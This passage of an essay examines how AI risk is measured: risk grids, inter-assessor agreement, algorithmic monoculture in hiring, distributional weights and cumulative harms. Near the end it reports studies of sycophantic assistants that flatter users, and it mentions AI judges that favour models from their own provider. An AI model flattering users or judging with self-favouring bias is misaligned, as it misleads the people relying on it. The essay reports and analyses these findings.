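Suppose the company tests its tool on ten applications from well-qualified carers and the tool ranks all ten correctly. A *frequentist*, who defines probability by how often something happens, may estimate the chance of a wrong ranking at zero out of ten. Multiplying zero by any severity gives a risk of zero.

A Bayesian treats probability as a degree of belief, starting with a prior estimate and revising it with new evidence. If she initially considered every failure rate equally likely, ten successful tests would leave her with an estimate of one in twelve, or about 8 per cent. After a thousand successes the estimate would be about 0.1 per cent, but it would never reach zero. A careful frequentist would not claim zero either, because ten successful tests would let him say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 26 per cent.

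A provider could exploit either approach. If it reports only observed frequencies, it has a reason to collect little data, because a harm it never looks for has an observed frequency of zero. If it uses the Bayesian method, it can choose a convenient prior. For example, it could assume that the tool fails once in a million cases and give that assumption as much weight as a million tests. Five failures in a thousand real tests would then raise the estimate only to about six in a million, although the tool failed in one of every 200 tests.

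Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. For the ten tests, these would be 0, 8 and 26 per cent, and a regulator who saw all three would realise that ten tests are not enough. A regulator could also insist on the cautious figure, the upper end of the plausible range, but this would sometimes impose duties on harmless products.

More testing does not help much with events that have no precedent. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of somebody using AI to create a biological weapon. It is similarly hard to estimate whether ranking software will weaken equality in the labour market, because there are too few comparable labour markets in which to count failures. Without such data, the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior, and even more so when the harm is decades away.

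### A unit for severity

Severity is harder to measure than probability, partly because many harms leave no visible trace. Someone whose employer secretly monitors her messages may lose no money and suffer no injury, but she has less control over her life and may become afraid to speak freely. People also value the same thing differently. A house, for example, can be worth more to its owner than to any buyer. An assessor may also have to follow a system's effects through millions of later decisions to know how much harm it has done.

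To add up different harms, an assessor needs a common unit, usually money. Money works well enough for damaged property or lost wages, and courts sometimes apply it to rights. An EU court, for example, ordered the European Commission to pay a person €400 for unlawfully transferring their data outside the EU. But compensating one person does not put a price on free expression or democracy, which nobody owns or trades. According to Gasiola and colleagues, the Commission stated in its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act that it could not quantify the impact on fundamental rights, at least not in money. The Commission also left social and environmental well-being out of the proposed requirements because it considered them too vague for a law and too hard to put into practice.

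An *ordinal scale* needs no unit because it ranks harms without measuring how far apart they are. Most people would agree that losing access to a profession is worse than losing an interview, even if they could not put a figure on either. *AI Harmonics* (2025) proposes an ordinal method on the grounds that rankings require fewer unjustified assumptions than numerical values and cope better with inconsistent judgements. Gasiola and colleagues think court decisions already provide some of the material for such rankings. When a court decides that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business in a particular case, it ranks one interest above the other, and a long series of such decisions could show how much weight the courts give to each.

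Ranks cannot be meaningfully multiplied, however, although many organisations multiply the levels on their grids. An "almost certain" but "minor" harm scores 5 × 2 = 10, and an "unlikely" but "major" one scores 2 × 4 = 8. If the five severity levels were worth 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 instead of 1 to 5, their order would be the same, but the two harms would score 50 and 2,000, so the second would rank far above the first.

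Harms that are only ranked by severity cannot be added together, which is a serious limitation for assessing diffuse harms. A ranking can place losing a career above giving an employer slightly too much personal information, but it cannot show whether one lost career is worse than a million people each giving slightly too much.

### Four rules for combining them

The AI Act does not specify how to combine probability and severity. One way is to multiply them to get the expected harm. Under a *severity-first* rule, the assessor sets aside every harm below a certain severity and then estimates the probability of the rest. A *probability-first* rule reverses the order. Suppose the ranking tool could cause the following harms, with severity measured on an agreed scale.

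| Harm | Probability | Severity | Expected harm | Severity first (20 or more) | Probability first (5% or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool collects slightly too much personal information | 90% | 2 | 1.8 | Set aside | Examined |
| Carers miss out on shortlists | 10% | 30 | 3 | Examined | Examined |
| A leak exposes applicants' medical details | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | Examined | Set aside |

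Ranking by expected harm puts the leak last, although it would be by far the worst event. Gasiola and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the method, because few people would treat a possible catastrophe as minor just because it is unlikely. The severity-first rule corrects this. It also saves money, because assessors don't have to estimate the probability of trivial harms. But it sets aside the excessive data collection, a typical diffuse harm, unless the assessor measures severity across all applicants combined.

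Gasiola and colleagues think the AI Act implicitly puts severity first. With some exceptions, it prohibits the police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public, however unlikely harm is on a given day. Probability matters later, for instance when a provider argues that a system listed as high-risk poses no significant risk.

Their fourth rule is *balancing*. The regulator considers the expected harm without regulation, the benefits of the system's purpose, how much regulation would reduce the harm, and the cost of regulating. It then chooses the lightest treatment that leaves an acceptable risk. This explains some features of the AI Act that the other rules do not. For example, employers may use software to infer their staff's emotions only for medical or safety reasons, because those purposes are better even though the danger to privacy is the same.

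Balancing is closest to how legislators usually think. It also requires the most estimates, and somebody again has to compare things measured in different units, such as the money that employers save and the interviews that carers lose. A company that wanted a low rating could exaggerate the benefits of its product as well as understate the harm.

### How a grid can rank risks backwards

In a 2008 mathematical study of risk grids, the risk analyst Tony Cox found that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, often less than 10 per cent. It can also rate the smaller of two risks higher.

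The simplest grid measures probability and severity from 0 to 1 and divides each scale at 0.5. A risk with a probability of 0.49 and a severity of 0.49 is rated Low because it is in the lower half of both scales. A risk with a probability of 0.51 and a severity of 0.02 is rated Medium because it is in the upper half of one. But the expected harm (probability times severity) is about 0.24 for the first risk and 0.01 for the second, so the grid gives the lower rating to the risk with more than twenty times the expected harm.

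The errors are worst when the most severe harms are also the least likely. Suppose the probability and severity of every risk on this grid add up to 0.75. Each risk rated Low then has an expected harm above 0.125, and each risk rated Medium has one below 0.125. The grid ranks every such pair in the wrong order, so ranking them at random would be more accurate. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's results, notes that this pattern is quite common, because many projects combine frequent small risks with rare severe ones. The possible harms of AI often follow this pattern too, ranging from slight daily losses of privacy to disasters that may never happen.

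Adding levels reduces these errors but does not remove them. If the five levels in the Australian grid were equally wide, a "likely" and "moderate" risk with an expected harm of 0.47 could be rated only Medium, while an "unlikely" and "severe" risk with an expected harm of 0.17 would be rated High. This may be intentional, since officials may want to give severity extra weight, but they should say so if they do.

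### Calculation or deliberation

Some critics would rely much less on calculation. Budish (2021), in *AI's Risky Business*, argues that the quantitative approach rests on the mistaken beliefs that science can measure almost any risk and that it can do so without political judgement. AI changes too quickly for reliable methods of measurement to develop, and its effects differ from one population to another. Some of its greatest dangers also concern contested ideas such as fairness. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has listed 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, and somebody must choose one before anyone can measure how unfair the ranking tool is. One definition might require employers to shortlist carers at the same rate as other applicants, while another might require this only for equally qualified applicants.

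Budish describes a trade dispute over the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with certain growth hormones. A World Trade Organization panel ruled against the ban in 1997, holding that a risk assessment is a scientific examination that excludes social value judgements. The appeal body also ruled against the ban but rejected this reasoning. It held that an assessment may include factors that laboratories cannot quantify, and that the relevant risk is the risk "in human societies as they actually exist".

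His alternative is an assessment based on discussion. Scientists would still supply figures, but the people affected would help decide what counts as a risk, and they would receive training and technical help to take part properly. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, makes a similar proposal for the AI Act's fundamental rights assessments. Affected groups and independent experts would discuss possible harms, and the deployer would document the discussion.

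Budish acknowledges the drawbacks of deliberation, which is slow and has results that are hard to predict. Two countries could reach opposite conclusions about the same product, and a government could use a vague notion of risk to protect its own companies from foreign competition. A company developing hiring software might not know for months which rules will apply to it.

In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) also raise a moral objection to quantifying risk. A regulator that accepts a 2 per cent error rate in hiring software may be accepting discrimination against some of the people in that 2 per cent, although a right is supposed to protect everyone. Like Kaminski, they warn that assessors tend to ignore whatever they have not quantified. They acknowledge that numbers make it easier to set limits, compare designs and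 monitor a product in use, but they see no generally accepted way to measure risks to fundamental rights.

Gasiola and colleagues reply that quantification and fundamental rights are compatible. Unless a regulator treats all AI systems the same, it has to decide which ones threaten rights more seriously. Courts already judge how serious an interference with a right is when they decide whether it is proportionate. A severity-first rule can also protect the core of a right absolutely, by prohibiting certain practices regardless of their benefits or how likely the harm is.

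This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that violations of rights can't be compared at all. But the quantification that Gasiola and colleagues defend is often only a ranking, which is much weaker than the calculation Budish attacks, and Budish accepts that figures have a place. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about who does the ranking, and even there they are fairly close, since Gasiola and colleagues consider the choice of method political and don't want to leave it to providers.

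It seems sensible to let the company count how many carers its tool wrongly rejects and let a wider group decide how much that matters. But deliberation alone would not prevent risk hacking, because a company allowed to choose its own statistics could also choose which carers to invite.

### Do independent assessors agree?

If people can measure these risks reliably, assessors who examine the same system with the same evidence should give it similar ratings. Several recent studies have tested something close to this.

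Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, asked five AI ethics experts to choose the AI Act's risk level for two open-source systems. All five considered a résumé-ranking tool high-risk. The other system predicts bodily characteristics from medical scans. Three experts considered it high-risk, one thought it was prohibited and one could not tell. The experts had already seen an automated tool's proposed level, which may have increased their agreement. Because the Act classifies hiring software by its purpose, they could also agree about the résumé tool without estimating how much harm it does.

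Some practitioners find even this kind of classification difficult. In *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), 67 employees of a multinational company used an online questionnaire to classify their own AI systems, and 21 reported trouble with particular questions. The study did not test whether two people would classify the same system the same way.

Agreement can be much worse when people judge harm directly. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated an AI system's responses about mental health. One expert gave 170 responses a 4 for maintaining appropriate boundaries, and another gave 163 of the same responses a 2. The experts also rated the severity and likelihood of any harm, and these two ratings had a correlation of 0.914, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The paper concludes that the experts were relying on a general impression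 of danger. If so, an assessor who multiplies the two ratings mostly counts the same impression twice.

Assessors agree better when each level of a rating scale refers to something they can observe. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) defined the severity of attacks on AI agents by the actions that the agents took. Three AI models that judged the records reached an agreement of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But when a later step made an earlier action more harmful, all three rated only the worst single action and missed the escalation. Assessors could easily miss cumulative harms in the same way, however well they agreed. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), in which four people classified 87 requirements of the AI Act, notes that agreement among people with similar professional backgrounds shows consistency but not that their interpretation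 is right.

*SHARP* (2026) found that AI judges agreed only moderately when they ranked prompts by the severity of the social harm in models' responses, and that agreement varied with the kind of harm.

Small disagreements matter when a rating triggers legal duties. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 safeguards on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60 per cent of cases and were within one level of each other in all but one. That may be good enough for an internal review, but on the Australian grid a difference of one level can decide whether a department must carry out a full assessment. *AgentStripes* (2026), which rates how mature AI agents are, shows how much small disagreements can affect an overall level. When the researchers changed the file of evidence, the individual ratings still agreed well, but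 the overall levels matched for only 11 of 22 projects, no better than chance.

The choice of assessor can also affect the result. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that the share of a medical model's responses judged appropriate changed by up to 20 percentage points depending on which AI model judged them. The judges also somewhat favoured models from their own provider. A company that can choose its judge therefore has another opportunity for risk hacking.

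In these studies, independent assessors did not estimate the probability and severity of societal harm from a system in use. Such a test would not be very difficult to run. Ten teams could receive the ranking tool and the company's test results and customer list, and each could define the harm to carers, estimate its probability and rate its severity. Five of the teams could include carers, which would show whether the participation that Budish recommends shifts the ratings or only makes them more varied. If the teams agreed on how many interviews carers would lose but not on how serious that was, better data would not resolve their disagreement.

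## Who bears the harm

Suppose those ten teams agreed that the ranking tool wrongly rejects qualified applicants 10,000 times a year, and that each rejection has a severity of 1. The expected harm is then 10,000, whether 10,000 people are each rejected once or 500 people are each rejected twenty times. Most people in the first case will apply elsewhere and forget about it, while those in the second may be out of work for a year.

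A defender of the method can correct this by rating the severity of everything that happens to a person instead of each rejection separately. If the severity of n rejections were n², the first case would still score 10,000, but the second would score 500 × 20² = 200,000. The square is arbitrary, but any scale on which the twentieth rejection counts more than the first would separate the two cases. Expected harm can therefore account for repetition in principle, but the assessor would need to know how often each person had been rejected, and nobody who assesses a single employer's use of the tool has that information.

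### Ten employers and one tool

Suppose a group of qualified people all apply to the same ten employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them. If the ten tools' errors are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly reject a particular person is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same tool with the same cut-off, the chance is 10 per cent.

| | Ten independent tools | One shared tool |
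|---|---|---|
| Error rate in each employer's assessment | 10% | 10% |
| Total wrongful rejections | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| People never wrongly rejected | about 349 | about 900 |
| People wrongly rejected by all ten | almost certainly none | about 100 |

Each tool passes or fails the same assessment in both cases. The shared tool harms fewer people, which a company could present as an advantage, but it leaves about 100 of them with no alternative.

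*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) used the term *algorithmic monoculture* for a market in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, and noted the common worry that it could lock some applicants out. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed measuring this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A result of 1 means the failures overlap no more than chance would predict.

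Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, give an example in which three companies consider the same ten excellent candidates and each wrongly rejects two, an error rate of 20 per cent. If all three reject the same two, the measure is 0.2 ÷ 0.2³ = 25, meaning that rejection by every company is 25 times as common as it would be if the companies' errors were independent. If each rejects a different two, the measure is zero and everyone still has a chance of a job.

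The early experiments partly supported the theory. In the 2022 study, models trained on the same data failed the same people more often, but models adapted from the same large general-purpose model did so only when adapted in certain ways. Toups and colleagues then examined commercial systems for recognising speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of texts. On one set of spoken commands, three companies' systems had error rates of 22, 26 and 47 per cent. If the errors had been independent, all three systems would have misunderstood about 2.7 per cent of the recordings, but all three misunderstood 12.9 per cent. Some of those recordings may have been difficult, and the researchers deliberately did not correct for that.

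They also found that improving a product did little for the people whom every product failed. When a company improved its system, only 10 per cent of the cases it newly corrected were ones that both competitors got wrong, although such cases made up 27 per cent of those it could have corrected. One Amazon system corrected 303 mistakes on a set of reviews, and none of them was a case that both competitors had got wrong. An assessor who recorded only the lower error rate would have reported progress and missed that the cases every system got wrong had not improved.

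### Four million real applications

These tests did not involve real job applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used software from one company, pymetrics, which has applicants play online games and recommends those whose play resembles that of an employer's existing staff. Pymetrics used 555 models for 1,746 jobs, and 42 models served more than one employer. It kept applicants' game results for 330 days and reused them if they applied for another job in that time.

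Of the people who applied for four jobs, 10 per cent got no recommendation from the software. If each application had independently faced the average rejection rate of 41.8 per cent, the figure would have been about 3 per cent. Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten jobs, 4 per cent got no recommendation. That is only about 20 people, but the researchers found more repeated rejection than chance would predict at every number of applications.

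For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every company was about what independent decisions would produce. This suggests that a common supplier makes a difference, but differences between the two groups of applicants weaken the comparison. The economists designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and a weak applicant will be rejected repeatedly even if every employer judges independently. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality.

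One study ran 939 applicants through 495 of a company's hiring models. At least 52 models accepted each applicant, so nobody was rejected by all of them. But to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below one in a thousand, people would have to apply for about 25 jobs similar to those they had chosen. If the models' decisions were independent, ten applications would be enough.

Buying from different suppliers may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to score the same résumés and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, whereas random choices would have left out only 0.3 per cent. Some of them were no doubt unsuited to the job, but the study also found that the more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistakes,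 even when different companies had built them. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that leading models' errors coincided more than 75 per cent of the time when the models had to choose between two candidates, but less often than chance would predict when they could decline to choose.

### The jobs still go to somebody

The best reply to this comes from Hedden and Raghavan (2026), the latter of whom had helped to start the discussion. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* points out that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. Under a shared ranking, the first employer hires the top candidate, the next hires the runner-up, and so on, so rejection by one employer doesn't mean rejection by all. The comparison of 10 per cent with one in ten billion depends on employers applying a fixed cut-off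 and leaving posts empty if too few people pass it.

Using many algorithms can also harm applicants. A candidate whom every employer ranks second may never be hired if each employer has a different favourite. Kim and colleagues tested a related prediction by simulating a market in which each firm hired one person and each person took one job. With a single shared model, the applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, because the strongest had several offers to choose from. The number of applications a person could send also mattered less. Applying to 30 firms instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chances under a shared model, but multiplied them by seven when firms chose at random.

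Hedden and Raghavan are right that sharing an algorithm does not in itself raise total unemployment, and anyone who claims it does needs separate evidence. They accept that the choice of algorithms affects who goes without a job. If nothing is known about the algorithms, each group is as likely to lose out when employers share one as when they use different ones. But they concede that a shared algorithm is more dangerous if every available algorithm is strongly biased against some group. The ranking tool's penalty for career gaps is milder than the bias in their example, but it is known to disadvantage carers, who will therefore too often be left without a job. They add that discrimination is easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in ninety, which is true if someone checks for it.

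### Results for each group

The most common remedy is to report results separately for men and women, for ethnic groups, or for people with and without career gaps. Under the *four-fifths rule*, US regulators may investigate if an employer's selection rate for one group is less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group and the difference is statistically significant.

Across all the pymetrics data, the software recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, which satisfies the rule. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately, about 11 per cent of the jobs failed it for Black applicants, and those jobs received 26 per cent of Black applicants' applications. Equal recommendation rates in those jobs would have meant 11,513 more recommendations for Black applicants and 29,320 more for Asian applicants. These disparities were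 not visible in the combined figures, just as combined figures could look equal if a company recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses. New York City's law on hiring algorithms still appears to let a supplier merge data from several employers for its bias audit.

An assessor therefore has to divide the data by job to find discrimination and combine it by person to find repeated rejection. Combining it is harder because it requires linking an applicant's records across employers, which raises privacy problems. Comparing results by group also can't reveal repeated rejection if the people affected share no protected characteristic. For example, applicants whom every model scores poorly because of how they play a balloon game in a hiring assessment don't belong to any group that a regulator would think to check.

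### Weights for the worse-off

Another repair is to count a loss more heavily if it falls on someone who has less. In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations, allowed for this in Circular A-4, its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. A notice in the Federal Register announced that the new circular replaced the version from 2003. Xie, in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, notes that the final text kept the draft's recommendations on *distributional weights*. The weight for an income group was

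w = (y ÷ m)⁻¹·⁴

where y is the group's median income and m is the median for the country. A dollar lost by people on half the median income counts as about $2.64, and a dollar gained by people on twice the median counts as about 38 cents.

Suppose the ranking tool costs carers $1 million a year in wages and brings employees and shareholders $1.5 million. The carers have half the median income, and the employees and shareholders have twice the median. The tool produces a net benefit of $500,000 if every dollar counts equally. Weighting by income counts the loss as $2.64 million and the gain as $0.57 million, so the tool does more harm than good.

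The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) defends the weights on the grounds that an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. An unweighted sum treats the two dollars as equal, so it also rests on a judgement about people's welfare. The economist Viscusi, in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*, objects that the weights turned a test of efficiency into a tool for redistribution. Many economists would leave redistribution to taxes and benefits, which can reach poor people directly. This is reasonable if the redistribution happens, but a carer who loses an interview because of a hiring tool is unlikely to be compensated.

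*Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) describes the weights as a new option for agencies and discusses the modelling and data problems they create. Agencies had little time to solve these problems, since the guidance applied only from March 2024 and OMB withdrew it in February 2025, restoring the 2003 version.

The weights would have helped only partly with AI in any case. They apply only to losses expressed in money, which excludes many harms to rights. They also depend only on income, so a carer on the median income has a weight of 1 whether she is rejected once or twenty times.

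### What a Gini index would have to measure

Economists usually measure inequality of income with the *Gini index*, which could equally well measure how unevenly a harm falls. An assessor would line people up from the least harmed to the most harmed and draw a *Lorenz curve*, which plots the share of the total harm borne by the first 10 per cent of people, the first 20 per cent and so on. If everyone bears the same amount, the curve is a straight diagonal. The more unequal the shares, the further it sags below the diagonal. The index is

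G = 1 − 2A

where A is the area under the curve. Among 10,000 applicants who are each wrongly rejected once, G is 0. If 500 of them are each rejected twenty times and the other 9,500 never, G is 0.95. The index thus separates the two cases that expected harm treats as equal.

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, extend the Lorenz curve to several quantities at once, replacing the area around the curve with a solid shape called a *Lorenz zonoid*. For every possible subset of the observations, they plot its share of the observations against its share of each quantity. In their example of five observations with two values each, the largest observation is one fifth of the group but has 7/19 of the first total and 9/29 of the second. If all five were identical, every point would lie on a straight line, but inequality spreads the points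 into a fatter shape.

Giudici and colleagues apply the mathematics to 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, each rated for ten types of harm. For each type, they count the incidents at each of five severity levels, with separate counts for direct, indirect and inferred harm. The rows of their table are therefore severity levels, and the index measures how unevenly incidents are distributed among them. A high index means that most incidents have the same rating, even if that rating is the lowest. The mathematics would also suit a table in which each row was a person and the columns were lost interviews, lost privacy and lost pay.

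Environmental harm has the highest concentration index, 0.461, but ranks last on the researchers' separate measure of direct severity. The index would be 0.462 if every incident had the same rating, so environmental harm ranks first because nearly all the incidents have the same low rating for it. Malicious content has the highest direct severity and the lowest concentration index. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index doesn't show that a harm is more severe or affects more people, but they still suggest that it may help to identify priorities. It is hard to see why it would. Their calculation also leaves out who was harmed, although the tracker records this.

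*AI Harmonics*, the related ordinal method, comes closer to showing who suffers. It sorts 816 expert annotations of incidents among nine groups of people and organisations. It then ranks the groups by how serious harm to them is, from artists at the bottom to the general public at the top, in an order meant only as an illustration. The score is the area under a curve that plots each group's rank against the cumulative share of annotations.

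| Measure | What is distributed | Among whom or what | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index of rejections | Wrongful rejections | Applicants | A few people bear most of the harm |
| Giudici and colleagues' indices | Incidents | Five severity levels | Most incidents have similar ratings |
| *AI Harmonics* score | Annotations of incidents | Nine ranked groups | The harm falls mostly on groups ranked near the top |

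A harm that fell entirely on artists would score only 0.06 under this method, despite being highly concentrated, while one that fell entirely on the general public would score 0.94. The score for political and economic harm, the highest at 0.85, could range from 0.13 to 0.86 depending on how the groups are ranked. Small random changes to the ranking made little difference to which harms scored highest, so the method is stable once people roughly agree on whose harm matters most, but that agreement is difficult to reach and the score can't help people reach it.

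### Young workers and the average

Average employment figures can hide losses to one group, even where no hiring tool is involved. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used US payroll records to track employment in jobs with different levels of exposure to AI. Between late 2022 and July 2025, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 6 per cent, while the number of older workers in those occupations rose by 6 to 9 per cent. After allowing for changes that affected whole firms, the paper estimated a relative decline of 13 per cent for the younger group.

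Suppose young people hold 8 per cent of the jobs in an occupation. If the number of young workers falls by 6 per cent while the number of older workers rises by 8 per cent, total employment still grows by almost 7 per cent. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that AI had done no harm there.

Whether AI caused the decline is disputed. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic stopped recruiting. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found a similar pattern when they excluded technology firms. They also compared workers within the same firm, which removes shocks that affect all its staff equally. But a firm that cuts back on office work for reasons unrelated to AI may also stop hiring juniors first, and this comparison would not fully remove that effect.

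By contrast, researchers at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found in 2025 that the US labour market as a whole had shown no clear disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, though a measure of the whole market could easily miss a change among people in their early twenties. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1 per cent. This is stronger evidence against a general effect, because the researchers knew who used chatbots, but it is weaker evidence about people whom firms never hired. The Danish data end in 2024 and the American payroll figures in mid-2025, when AI could do much less office work than it can now.

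If AI is reducing the number of junior jobs, an assessment of any one product would probably miss it. A company that stops advertising these jobs has no applicants to reject, so there is no wrongful decision to count and no applicant to complain. Payroll records broken down by age and occupation can show the decline, and linking them to when firms adopted AI would help establish whether AI caused it.

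## Small harms that add up

Junior jobs can disappear without any company deciding to stop training people. Suppose that over ten years 100 AI systems reach a trade such as accounting, and that each takes over 1 per cent of the remaining junior tasks from which people learn the work. The share left at the end is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so about 63 per cent of the tasks have gone. An assessor who examined any one of the systems would have found a loss of 1 per cent at most, which is hard to rate above "minor" on the Australian grid. All 100 assessments could be accurate.

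In this example, the effects roughly add up. If each system took 1 per cent of the original tasks rather than 1 per cent of those remaining, no tasks would be left. Anyone with a list of the systems could calculate the total effect.

Feedback makes the combined harm harder to estimate. With fewer junior tasks, fewer people learn the trade, so firms struggle to hire experienced staff and buy more software to replace them. Suppose the first system removes 1 per cent of the remaining tasks, the second removes 1.02 per cent, and each later share is also 2 per cent larger than the one before. After 100 systems, about 96 per cent of the tasks would be gone. Nobody could predict this by testing the systems separately, because the growth comes from how firms respond.

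An effect can also go unnoticed until it crosses a threshold. If a trainee needs at least half of the original tasks to become competent, the first 68 systems leave enough tasks. The 69th reduces the remaining share to just below half, and the trade stops producing competent people, even though the company behind it did nothing worse than those behind the first 68. An assessor who looked at the 40th system would have correctly concluded that nobody's training had suffered.

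Small benefits also add up. The same software might make accounts cheaper for a million small businesses, and new junior tasks might appear. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but the arithmetic still shows that a long list of minor ratings is poor evidence that the total is minor.

### Thousands of small farms

Environmental regulators had this problem long before AI. *When risk-based regulation aims low* (Black and Baldwin, 2012) examines how agencies in the UK and Ireland deal with low risks. A farm that washes a little effluent from its milking parlour into a river does hardly any damage, but thousands of farms doing the same can release more than the river can absorb. An agency can record thousands of low risks by rating each farm, or one very large risk by rating the practice of washing out milking parlours. Black and Baldwin call this choice *bundling*.

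Most AI assessments cover one system at a time, like the farm-by-farm rating. Article 9 of the AI Act applies to a single provider's system, and Canada's questionnaire applies to a single department's. If regulators grouped systems by activity, they would assess the 100 accounting systems together for the loss of junior work, and the combined harm would not be minor.

Black and Baldwin also point out that "low risk" in an agency's ranking means low priority. An agency may rate only as many risks "high" as its staff can handle. Black and Baldwin suggest separating stable low risks from those that may change or accumulate, and inherently low risks from those that good management keeps low. The sequel, also called *When risk-based regulation aims low*, gives regulators a matrix for choosing how closely to watch each type of site.

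Officials in Black and Baldwin's survey did still monitor low-risk sites, mostly with the same inspections and audits they used for high-risk sites, but less often or less thoroughly. They thought their agencies were generally good at noticing when a risk changed, although many called this very difficult and said they often depended on complaints. They also said that government pressure to reduce burdens on business was an obstacle. These officials were judging their own agencies, and senior staff were less satisfied than those in the field. But the AI Act does not provide even occasional inspections for most software outside its high-risk list. Complaints are also less likely to help, since a trainee accountant who never knew a task existed is unlikely to complain about missing it.

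### Trajectory neglect

Effects can also accumulate in one person's use of one system. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer may be sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, but over many sessions the assistant may keep confirming the same story and, if it has a memory, tailor its reassurance to what the person has accepted before. Li, Jiang and Liu call the tendency to underestimate such harms *trajectory neglect*, which they think arises because people who work on safety concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents.

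Harms that build up over repeated use are hard to see. A slow loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves no record that a reviewer can copy and inspect, as a dangerous answer does. These harms are also hard to attribute. If a person grows lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be making her lonelier, or she may be using it because she is lonely. Measuring the harms is difficult too, because researchers have to choose an outcome, a starting point and a duration, and searching many subgroups for people who got worse can produce false alarms.

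Li and colleagues draw on research about social media, where people's choices and what they see influence each other. In one study, users who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it again. A moderator who checked posts one by one would miss this change. Another study found that social media use was associated with higher well-being for some adolescents, lower well-being for others, and little change for the rest. Li and colleagues treat this research as a guide to what to measure. Neither result shows that social media harms people in general, let alone that chatbots do.

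Repeated use is not in itself a harm. People may return to an assistant because it helps them, and in one week-long study, AI companions briefly reduced loneliness after each use. An assessor therefore has to name a bad outcome and show that use contributes to it, not just count hours of use.

The two longer studies they cite lasted only three and four weeks. In the first, using a *sycophantic* assistant, one that agrees with or flatters its user too readily, affected how people sought advice and left them less satisfied with real social interactions. In the second, researchers assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use and found no significant differences between the groups. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so the chatbot may not have been the cause.

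The main objection Li and colleagues consider is that long studies are expensive and could delay useful products. They answer that the amount of evidence required should depend on the product, with far more for a permanent personal adviser than for a tool with one isolated task. This is sensible for harms to individual users, but it doesn't help with the 100 accounting systems, because each is a limited tool that would need little evidence.

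### Doctors who worked with AI

Some of the most direct evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done without AI in the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous growth, in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent).

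The software may not have caused the drop. The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and the patients in the two periods differed somewhat. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the software arrived, from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload might explain the drop. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent on the inspection.

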